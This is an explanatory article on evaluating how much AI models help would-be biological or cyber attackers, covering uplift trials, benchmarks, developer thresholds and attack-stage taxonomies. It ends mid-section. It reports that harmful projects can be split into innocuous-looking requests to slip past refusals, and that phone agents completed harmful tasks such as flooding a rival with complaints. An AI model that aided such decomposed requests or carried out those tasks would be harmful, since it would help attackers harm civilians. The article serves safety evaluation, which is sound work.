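# Whole-pathway testing of AI misuse: measuring uplift from intent to attack

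## What uplift means and how AI misuse is tested

Whole-pathway testing assesses how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model would help someone who wanted to carry out a serious attack, such as one using a biological weapon or targeting a computer network. The models that matter most are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google DeepMind's Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write programs and work through long tasks with software tools. Some of the abilities that make them useful to a biologist or a network engineer would also help an attacker, so developers test new models for misuse before release.

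Many of those tests score a model's answers one at a time. A whole-pathway test instead measures how far someone gets through the full sequence of work an attack requires. This matters because a model can answer expert questions very well and still make little difference to whether a beginner could complete the attack.

### Uplift, baseline and pathway

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. For example, suppose 100 people who have never made bread try to bake a sourdough loaf with cookbooks and a search engine, and 40 succeed. Another 100 beginners use the same tools plus an AI model, and 50 succeed. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a 1.25-fold increase in success. Testers compare two similar groups because the same people would no longer be beginners on a second attempt. The first group's 40% success rate is the baseline, meaning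 what people achieve without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. Even a model that could provide every recipe would produce no uplift if the cookbooks already served the bakers just as well.

Testers and developers choose different baselines for measuring uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, let their comparison group use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube but blocked AI models. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year excludes the help people already get from newer AI models. A new model would tend to show less uplift if it were measured against today's internet, where capable models are easy to access.

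A pathway is the full sequence of stages, such as planning, acquisition, production and dissemination, that an actor would have to complete to get from intent to attack. Help at one stage does not automatically carry over to the next. Some of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that written instructions convey poorly. Laboratory workers learn through practice how to keep cells alive and free of contamination, much as bakers learn by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. A model might make planning much easier without reducing the difficulty of this hands-on work.

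Safeguards are the measures that keep a model's capabilities from being misused: training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers), monitoring, and limits on access. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response when someone gets past the others. Testers have to state whether the safeguards were on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial measured what the models could contribute, and an ordinary customer might have got less help. Safeguards can also differ between commercial releases of the same model. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).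 Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and the developer cannot recall the model.

### Four kinds of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts misuse tests into automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials. Automated assessments range from multiple-choice tests to long tasks that a model carries out with tools. These produce such different evidence that it helps to treat question benchmarks and agent tests separately.

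In a question benchmark, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the correct answers. Virologists with doctorates wrote the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover problems that come up in practical laboratory work. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on matters such as reading the literature and interpreting figures. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare. They are the most common form of response-level test, which scores a model's answers one at a time for accuracy, refusal or harmfulness. Scores in biology are already high. Zhang reports that when OpenAI assessed an open-weight model in August 2025, the best models on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting came within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts. But a written test can cover only the tacit knowledge that people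 can write down. It also doesn't measure whether a beginner would have known what to ask, or could have acted on the answer at a laboratory bench.

Expert red teaming puts specialists in the attacker's role. They question the model at length, try to get dangerous help from it, and give ratings or a written judgement of, for example, how well it plans experiments or whether it can tell a promising idea from a poor one. Based on the exercises on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic judged that the model multiplied a researcher's efforts but could not produce truly novel insights, according to Zhang. The method's main strength is that experts can follow up on vague answers, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions. But experts also have knowledge that many attackers would lack, and may spot a model's mistake that a novice would follow. Without a comparison group, the exercise can't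 show how the same work would have gone with a search engine. Zhang adds that the findings depend on which specialists take part and what resources they have.

Of these methods, only human trials with a control group measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The assessors who judged success did not know which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose one afterwards to suit the results. In a planning trial, participants write an attack plan, which experts grade but nobody carries out. In a laboratory trial, participants do physical work, usually on a substitute task, which is harmless but requires skills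 similar to those needed for a dangerous task.

A trial can have a control group and still test only part of the pathway. For example, in March 2026 researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley reported that novices with several models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search. A trial also doesn't show how other people would have done, or how the same people would have done with more time. Trials are slow, too. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, newer models had overtaken the mid-2025 models they tested.

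Automated agent tests have no human participant. Testers give the model a goal, software tools and a computing budget, let it act by itself, and record whether it reaches the goal or how many steps it completes. The method suits cybersecurity best, because the whole attack happens on computers. In biology, it can test only the work that people do at a computer. For cybersecurity, testers can build a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attacks and defence, and run a model against it repeatedly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on one such range that reproduces a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The paper calls it the best available public proxy for this kind of capability, though not a direct estimate of success in real crime, and notes that every run begins from the same point of entry. A model that succeeds once in a hundred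 runs is dangerous if the attacker can afford a hundred runs, so the score means little unless the testers say which attacker they have in mind.

### Where the idea of a pathway came from

People divided attacks into stages before language models existed. In 2011 the American defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. It was meant to help defenders, who can look for the easiest stage to block because an attacker has to complete all of them.

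Biosecurity specialists have also developed chains. OpenAI uses one with five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and Anterola and colleagues combined it with models from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The biological chains have less evidence behind them than the cyber ones. As Zhang points out, security researchers built their frameworks from records of what intruders had done, whereas a developer about to release a model has to reason about people who have not yet acted.

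### The developers' capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as an if-then commitment to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level. The developer's choice and wording of that level therefore determine what the tests have to establish.

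The table below covers chemical and biological weapons. Its first two rows follow Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026). The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from the company's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. The OpenAI rows follow the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the last row follows Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, both as Anterola and colleagues quoted them in July 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

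| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | To "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | To design and deploy a new agent end to end, work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
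| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | To create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | For the expert, to develop a highly dangerous new threat; for the model alone, to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios |

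All five describe a finished piece of work, and none mentions a test score. They end at different points. Anthropic's wording includes deployment, OpenAI's High threshold ends once the threat exists, and Google DeepMind's extends to the harm that follows. A model could in principle help people create a threat but not deploy it, which would count under OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also complains that the High threshold doesn't specify how many people the model has to help, so it might refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them.

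Anthropic has already had to rewrite CB-2 once because of this kind of problem. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to create or obtain weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 and to deploy them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that many existing models already gave such actors significant help if the phrase was read literally, but argued that this reading missed the risk it cared about. Version 3.3, of May 26, 2026, requires the model to substitute for the scarce specialist across the whole of the work, so useful help with one part of a project, which could have met the old wording, is no longer enough. A footnote sets the scale of harm at COVID-19 or worse.

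OpenAI may be the next to change its wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was revising its framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level also describes a whole task, in which a model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. This difference mattered in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, but only OpenAI had a formal commitment that such a result could trigger.

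The companies' latest published determinations for biology reflect a good deal of caution. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CB-1, and it has kept that position since. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached High but treated it as if it did, and it treated GPT-5.5 the same way in April 2026. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of its threshold. For CB-1 and High, "reached" therefore means that the developer could not comfortably rule out the capability, and nobody has shown that a novice with one of these models can complete an attack.

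Anthropic's models are closer to the CB-2 threshold than they used to be. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This is close to the wording the company had retired two weeks earlier. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, that judgment depends mostly on red teaming in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

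Those are reasonable things to look for, but looking for them is not the same as observing a team attempt the whole project. The automated evidence is even narrower. The system card for Claude Opus 5 lists two automated evaluations for CB-2, both computational tasks, while the threshold covers everything from design to dissemination. Anterola and colleagues find the same imbalance across the field. Existing biology tests concentrate on the early stages, where the barrier is mostly a lack of information, and there is no agreed way to test AI's contribution to the late stages, where the potential consequences are greatest. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its staff have to draw conclusions about a completed attack from partial results, without a fixed rule.

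## Why scoring single responses can misjudge risk

Response-level tests are deliberately narrow. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, an evaluator from SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests, explains that the main goal of each test is to measure one specific capability. That makes the result easy to interpret. But developers can go wrong when they use a collection of such results to judge how much a model would help someone finish a whole project. They can underestimate the help, because some of it builds up over many exchanges and doesn't show in any one answer. They can also overestimate it, because people often fail to turn good answers into results.

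### How response scores can be too low

Suppose a beginner wants to build a radio that picks up a local station. She has a box of parts, a hobby manual and an AI model. Over three weeks she asks the model 60 questions, such as what the coloured bands on a resistor mean and why she can hear only a hum. A grader reads the answers one at a time and scores each from 0 to 10 for how much it would help someone build a radio. No answer scores more than 2, because each deals with one small point that the manual also covers. But the radio works, and with the manual alone she would have given up in the first week because she couldn't tell which of its 200 pages explained the hum.

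This example is invented, so it shows only that a project can be finished even when the responses score low. Whether this also happens with dangerous projects depends on how help builds up across responses, and some of the possible mechanisms have much better evidence than others.

The simplest reason is that a user can spread a project over many requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that difficult misuse often consists of requests that look harmless one by one, while safety tests mostly check whether a model refuses openly dangerous ones. Actions can also look harmless one by one. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Some of the tasks involved flooding a business rival with complaints. A grader who saw only one complaint would have no reason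 to object, because each looks ordinary and the harm comes from the number of them.

Sun and colleagues also found that grading step by step can miss a project that succeeds by an unexpected route. They ran five agents on 50 tasks. In 113 of the 250 runs, the agent completed the task on a real phone but failed a separate test that compared its steps with one recorded solution.

A yes-or-no count of refusals can also miss partial help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that kept the task the same and varied only how hazardous its subject was. On the most sensitive prompts, nine of the 18 frontier models hedged but still gave part of the help. Refusal counts were also a poor guide to how well a model separated hazardous prompts from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 did this best but ranked only seventh for how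 often it refused. All the prompts described legitimate research, so this is evidence about how to score answers and doesn't show that any of the models helped an attacker.

Repeated troubleshooting is harder to capture, because each answer depends on what happened when the user tried the one before. Weidener and colleagues cite a laboratory project in which GPT-5 directed automated experiments on making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the system cut the cost by 40%, while people only prepared ingredients and handled supplies. Grading the first round of suggestions would not have shown how far the later rounds would get. But in this project the equipment fed measurements back to the model, whereas a beginner has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help.

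A model can also connect one stage to the next, or raise a point the user hadn't thought of. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, saw this happen in the summer of 2025, when an AI company hired him to test a model before release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the conversation moved from laboratory work to the later stages of an attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman said. The company added some safeguards after his testing, but he thought they weren't enough. He couldn't name the model because of a confidentiality agreement.

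A fixed set of questions would miss this kind of help because the tester has already decided what to ask. Such help could matter most in the later stages. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting says that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side. Small gains at several stages can also multiply into a larger overall gain.

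Relman's account is one expert's description of an unpublished conversation, with the usual limits of expert red teaming. The New York Times collected more than a dozen conversations from such testers and showed them to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies creative and realistic, and the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn thought the logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. The specialists and the companies were all judging text, and nobody had measured what a person could do with it.

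### What tools and revision add

Most response-level tests also stop at the first answer, but a real user can give the model specialist software and ask it to try again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, measured the difference this makes in one narrow area of biology. They gave 15 models 30 tasks, each asking for single changes to a protein that would strengthen a hazardous property. They looked up the suggestions in existing laboratory data on 187,695 such changes instead of making the proteins, and used software to estimate the effects of any that nobody had measured. The data covered about 84% of the models' final suggestions.

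The resulting risk score measures how many standard deviations a model's top three suggestions lie above the average change for the same protein. A model that chose at random would score about zero. Wang and colleagues took scores after one answer, after the model had seen results from biology software and revised its answer once, and after up to four rounds.

| How the average treats refusals | One answer | One revision with tools | Up to four rounds with tools |
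|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.359 | 0.407 | 0.475 |
| Counts them as zero | 0.249 | 0.275 | 0.317 |

With refusals excluded, the first revision raised the average score by 0.048, and later rounds raised it by another 0.068. A tester who stopped at the first answer would have missed about a quarter of the final score. Thirteen of the 15 models improved, and the average also rose when refusals counted as zero.

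The improvement was smaller than those averages suggest. The share of suggestions in the most hazardous tenth of the data went from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choice would give 10%, so the models had done most of what they could in their first answers. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 attempts, and its score on the few it answered rose from 0.287 to 0.754. Because the average weights all models equally, Claude Fable 5 accounts for about a quarter of the rise. The other 14 models improved by about 0.09 on average.

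Wang and colleagues can't say whether the tools or the extra deliberation caused the improvement. They tried a version with several rounds and no tools, but the results were too erratic to separate the two effects. The cause matters for deciding whether to restrict the tools, but less for deciding whether one answer is enough to judge a model, because the first answer understated the model's performance in either case.

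A computed score also leaves out most of what would have to happen before an attack. It covers one change to a protein at a time, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about how a protein with several changes would behave, what it would do in a living organism, or whether anyone could make it. They also didn't test what a biologist could have done with the same software and no language model, so the score doesn't measure uplift. A rise of 0.116 standard deviations can't be converted into a change in the likelihood of an attack.

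### Whether easier work draws in more people

The discussion so far has assumed a user who would have attempted the project anyway. If a model makes the work look manageable, people who would never have started might also try it. Dozens of experts told The New York Times that AI is one of several recent advances that increase biological risk by widening the pool of people who could cause harm. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

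Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, but biological attacks remain extremely rare.

That is good evidence that ability alone seldom leads to an attack. It is less informative about the people Amodei has in mind, who want to cause harm but lack the ability. People who spend years on a doctorate have usually chosen a career in science, and they may differ a great deal from someone who wants a weapon and has no other use for biology. But Amodei gives no figure for how many such people there are or how many would change their plans, and his argument depends on both. A human trial can't settle the matter, because researchers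 recruit the participants and give them the task, so the results show how well people do once they try but not how many would have tried. Anyone who wants to include this effect in an estimate of risk needs other evidence, such as studies of how attackers have chosen their methods.

### How response scores can be too high

The radio project could also have failed despite perfect scores. Suppose the model answers all 60 questions correctly and the grader gives every answer full marks. The radio still makes no sound, because the beginner makes poor solder joints and has swapped two wires without noticing, so she never mentions the swap.

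*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured a gap of this kind in a harmless field. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible causes and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high in the group without the models.

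The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when tested alone, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only some of the necessary details. Even when the model suggested a correct condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

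Standard tests were poor predictors of this. In several cases a model scored above 80% on examination questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to real users' results. Developers therefore can't assume that simulated novices will predict how human novices would do.

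The gap may not be the same size for misuse. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are much less capable than those available now. The participants were also dealing with someone else's symptoms and had little reason to persist, whereas an attacker could spend months on a project and learn to use the model better. The study does show that a model can be capable of answering correctly while its users do no better than people with a search engine.

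Physical work could widen the gap further. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that there is an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need to act. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but independent experts in the same article made similar points. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial tested this kind of difficulty directly.

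A test of the first response can also exaggerate how willing a model is to help. When Sun and colleagues looked only at how their phone agents reacted to an instruction, GPT-5.4 refused 37.9% of harmful tasks, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro 7.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.4%. Over complete runs on a real phone, they refused 76%, 20% and 14%, respectively. The agents had more chances to refuse as the purpose of a task became clearer.

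This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first-step figures cover 1,381 tasks and the complete runs only 50. In another test, which took the models through 144 tasks using recorded screens, refusal rates were almost the same as at the first step, but that test ended as soon as a model made a mistake, leaving the model fewer chances to refuse. Late refusals also didn't make every agent safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 43 of the 50 tasks, with human reviewers blocking the final harmful action.

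### The critics' demand for complete threat models

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes the argument about unused answers furthest. It reviews the public evidence for two threat models, or accounts of how a particular kind of AI could lead to harm. In one, language models give people information and help them plan. In the other, specialised AI tools for biology help them design more dangerous biological agents. The paper found research on both to be young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The studies that compared language models with ordinary internet access had not established a statistically significant increase in what people could do.

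Peppin and colleagues mainly object that information is usually only an early part of the chain. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to complete the later stages in the real world. They knew of no empirical study that linked better access to information with success at any of those stages. They recommend analysing the whole chain, paying more attention to models built specifically for biology, and running studies with proper comparison groups and realistic conditions. They say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, and describe biological harm from AI as a future risk that developers should keep assessing.

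Peppin and colleagues are right that a high score on a knowledge test doesn't establish that an attack has become more likely. But their conclusion that the models of the time posed no immediate risk goes further than the evidence allows. The trials they reviewed were small, and a small trial that finds no significant difference can easily miss a real one. Those trials also tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models are far more capable. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that such work requires. They treat this as a sign of high barriers, but it also means that a model that lowered those barriers even slightly could add a lot of people to a small group.

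The case that response scores understate the risk has a similar problem. Its supporters have shown that a test of single answers can miss help, and Wang and colleagues have measured part of what is missed. But their evidence comes from computer tasks, an automated laboratory and experts' impressions, none of which shows that a person got further through an attack pathway. Better benchmarks of the usual kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined developers' tests shortly after Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. They argue that new models soon score near the top of public benchmarks, and that it is unclear what those scores imply for biological risk. They add that existing evaluations do not fully answer the strongest sceptics.

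How much a developer can conclude from a response score depends on what the score measures. If a model often gets basic laboratory questions wrong, a beginner who relies on it will probably run into trouble at several stages, so low accuracy offers some reassurance. High accuracy is a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that a model helps its users, since Bean and colleagues' participants gained nothing from models that were correct about 95% of the time. A low harmfulness score for each answer offers the least reassurance, because a long project can consist almost entirely of questions that nobody would hesitate to answer.

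## Defining the actor, the scenario and the stages

To judge a long project as a whole, an evaluator first has to decide who is attempting it, what they want to achieve, and what work it would take. These choices can change the results for the same model. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that the meaning of a test result also depends on them, and that evaluators often leave them unstated or poorly documented.

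### The actor

Anterola and colleagues sort biological attackers into four tiers. BA1 is a novice with basic scientific training, and BA2 is someone with roughly master's-level skills. BA3 is a team of experts with doctorates and laboratory access, and BA4 is a state weapons programme. The tiers make developers' thresholds easier to compare. BA1 corresponds to Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's uplift level 1, while BA3 corresponds to CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical.

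But skill, team size and laboratory access all rise together across these tiers, and the definitions don't mention money or time. A wealthy amateur or a specialist with no budget would be hard to place. Zhang deals with this by rating an actor separately on six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Money runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million, for example, and time from under a day to more than six months. The tiers can be combined in 12,500 ways, so an evaluator has to choose a few profiles and explain the choice.

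Some of the limits come from records of past attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In an American dataset of 1,360 cases, only 272 had usable dates. About one in five of those took ten days or less to plan, and 98% took less than three years. Zhang treats these data as a rough proxy because they weren't collected to study AI-assisted attacks.

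The actor's profile affects how the test should work. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with a shared university laboratory and very little money. Because this person already knows the field, Zhang suggests recruiting participants with real expertise and testing whether the model helps them plan. Another example is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI but know less about their targets, so it matters more whether the model can fill gaps in their knowledge. Describing both simply as moderately capable would miss this difference.

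Actors are easy to misclassify even with written definitions. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer AI products, which fits the lowest tier of AI skill, but assigns the researcher to the second tier, which is meant for people who run their own models.

Developers' policies are often much vaguer about the actor. Zhang compared twelve developers' policies and found that the AI company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions. For cyberattacks, it described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe an actor.

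A clear description of the actor also doesn't guarantee that the test will represent them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND assumed a user with a background in the life sciences but no expertise in specialised biology software. This user would rely on an AI agent to run the software. To represent users with more knowledge, the researchers added biological detail to the agent's instructions. The extra detail did not reliably help the seven models they tested, and many of the models appeared to do worse on one task. The agents often failed because they mishandled data or had trouble working independently. A knowledgeable user might have noticed and corrected those mistakes, which more detailed instructions can't do.

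### Why evaluators usually assume intent

Zhang's six attributes all describe an actor's abilities, not what the actor wants. Anterola and colleagues include the number of attempted attacks per year in their risk model, but they give no figure for biology because too few sophisticated attacks have occurred to support one.

Researchers have practical reasons for leaving intent out. They can't recruit people who want to commit mass murder, and they can give participants a goal but not an attacker's motives. The developers' thresholds also concern what a model would make possible, and researchers can test that without knowing how many people would want to carry out an attack.

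Assuming intent leaves out how many people would try, which weapon they would choose, and whether they would persist through months of failure. A trial participant might keep going when a real plotter would lose interest, or give up when a fanatic would continue.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), from Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, want evaluations to account for the possibility that access to a model strengthens intent. Their paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, therefore starts its map of a biological attack with the decision to use a biological weapon. Of the 1,361 questions they wrote for the map, 181 relate to this decision. Those questions can show what a model would tell someone who is deciding, but not whether the answer would change the decision.

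### The scenario and the floor for harm

A scenario combines an actor with a target and a means of attack. Anterola and colleagues use a civilian population as the target in all their biological scenarios and vary the actor and the means. The two scenarios that matter most for the developers' thresholds are a novice using a known biological agent and an expert team using an enhanced or new one. Keeping the target fixed makes the scenarios easier to compare, but it leaves out attacks on agriculture or on a single person, which might require quite different work.

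The evaluator also has to say how much harm counts as success. Anterola and colleagues set the floor at more than 50 deaths from a single incident, a figure taken from California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is harm on the scale of COVID-19. An attack that killed 60 people would pass the Californian floor but fall far below Anthropic's threshold. One that killed ten would count as a failure under both, though it would be a serious crime.

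A high floor can therefore lead a test to miss the actors whom a model might help most. Ackerman and colleagues point out that people with little skill are more likely than highly capable ones to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still cause substantial harm. A lower floor may also make the stages less difficult, because a smaller attack may need less material and equipment. A model that couldn't help someone cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 might still help them reach a lower floor.

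### What counts as a stage

Once the scenario is fixed, the evaluator can list the work it would require. Several groups have published such lists for biology, and the lists begin and end at different points. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use seven steps to examine a protein-design model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses six stages to assess language models.

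| Source | Stages | Where it begins and ends | Where evasion appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release | From the idea to release | No separate stage |
| Anterola and colleagues | Six: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery, evasion | From the idea to evasion | Last stage |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Nine categories: weapon choice, target selection, agent choice, acquisition, production, weaponisation, delivery, attack enhancement, operational security | From the decision to use a biological weapon to increasing the attack's effects | Runs through all stages |
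| Qureshi and colleagues | Seven, including design, building and weaponisation | From intention to release | No separate stage |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release, amplification | From the idea to increasing the attack's effects | Part of acquisition |

If the list of stages ends at release, an attack counts as complete even if it harms nobody. When the scenario sets a minimum level of harm, the evaluator has to add the stages between release and harm or estimate that part separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers the stages from the development of the AI tool to the harm, so it can show where early measures, such as limiting what the tool can do, and later ones, such as reducing the severity of a pandemic, would take effect.

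Lists with similar numbers of stages can also describe different work. OpenAI's third stage, magnification, means producing more of the agent, while Anterola and colleagues' third stage, enhancement, means making it more dangerous. A novice who uses a known agent needs to produce enough of it but doesn't need to enhance it. Anterola and colleagues have no separate stage for production, so their list suits the expert scenario better than the novice one. Ackerman and colleagues avoid the problem by marking modification as optional and giving production its own category.

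Putting evasion last is also hard to justify. Suppliers screen orders when someone tries to obtain materials, and Anterola and colleagues already count that screening as a barrier to acquisition. If investigators identify an attacker afterwards, the attack has still taken place. Anterola and colleagues also call the first five stages the full chain when they discuss existing tests. Ackerman and colleagues treat operational security as continuous, which is more realistic because someone could discover a plot at any point. They can still test it, because they write separate questions about it.

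### From a map of tasks to test questions

A stage such as acquisition is too broad to test directly. Ackerman and colleagues' framework, which covers only bacterial threats, breaks each category into smaller and smaller parts, down to questions a person might ask a model.

The researchers drafted a map and asked ten biosecurity experts to correct it. The resulting map had nine categories divided into 27 elements. The same experts then identified 117 tasks that an attacker might carry out. They labelled each task as essential or merely helpful to the attacker, noted whether it applied to every attack or only some, and judged how much AI might help with it.

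Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The group included non-experts because a novice may ask different questions from a specialist. At least three people worked on each task, one of them an expert, and tasks where AI seemed most likely to help went to five. The group wrote 2,991 questions. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made no sense, that people could easily answer without AI, or that applied to terrorism in general, leaving 1,361.

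They developed these questions into a set of 1,010 prompts for testing models. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 specialists rated 942 answers from one open-source model for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

Linking each question to a task makes the scores more informative. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that answers only a quarter of a test's questions correctly. If those correct answers together explain how to complete one important task, the low overall score would understate the risk, but grouping the questions by task would reveal it.

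But the filtering also removes some kinds of help. The beginner who built a radio in the previous section asked only about points her manual covered, so the filtering might have discarded nearly all her questions, even though the model's help determined whether she finished. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model would also provide uplift if it found or combined information much faster than a person could. They also set aside the general questions about terrorism for possible use in other tests, although their earlier experiments had found that models could give a lot of operational help. Anyone assessing the whole pathway has to add that material back. Even then, the result is a response-level test, though one with good coverage.

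### Which stages have tests

Anterola and colleagues name the main barrier at each of their six stages and match existing tests to those barriers. The table below summarises their assessment. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test whether models can fix problems in laboratory procedures. Sequence-to-function tests measure whether models can predict what a biological sequence does or design one with a particular function.

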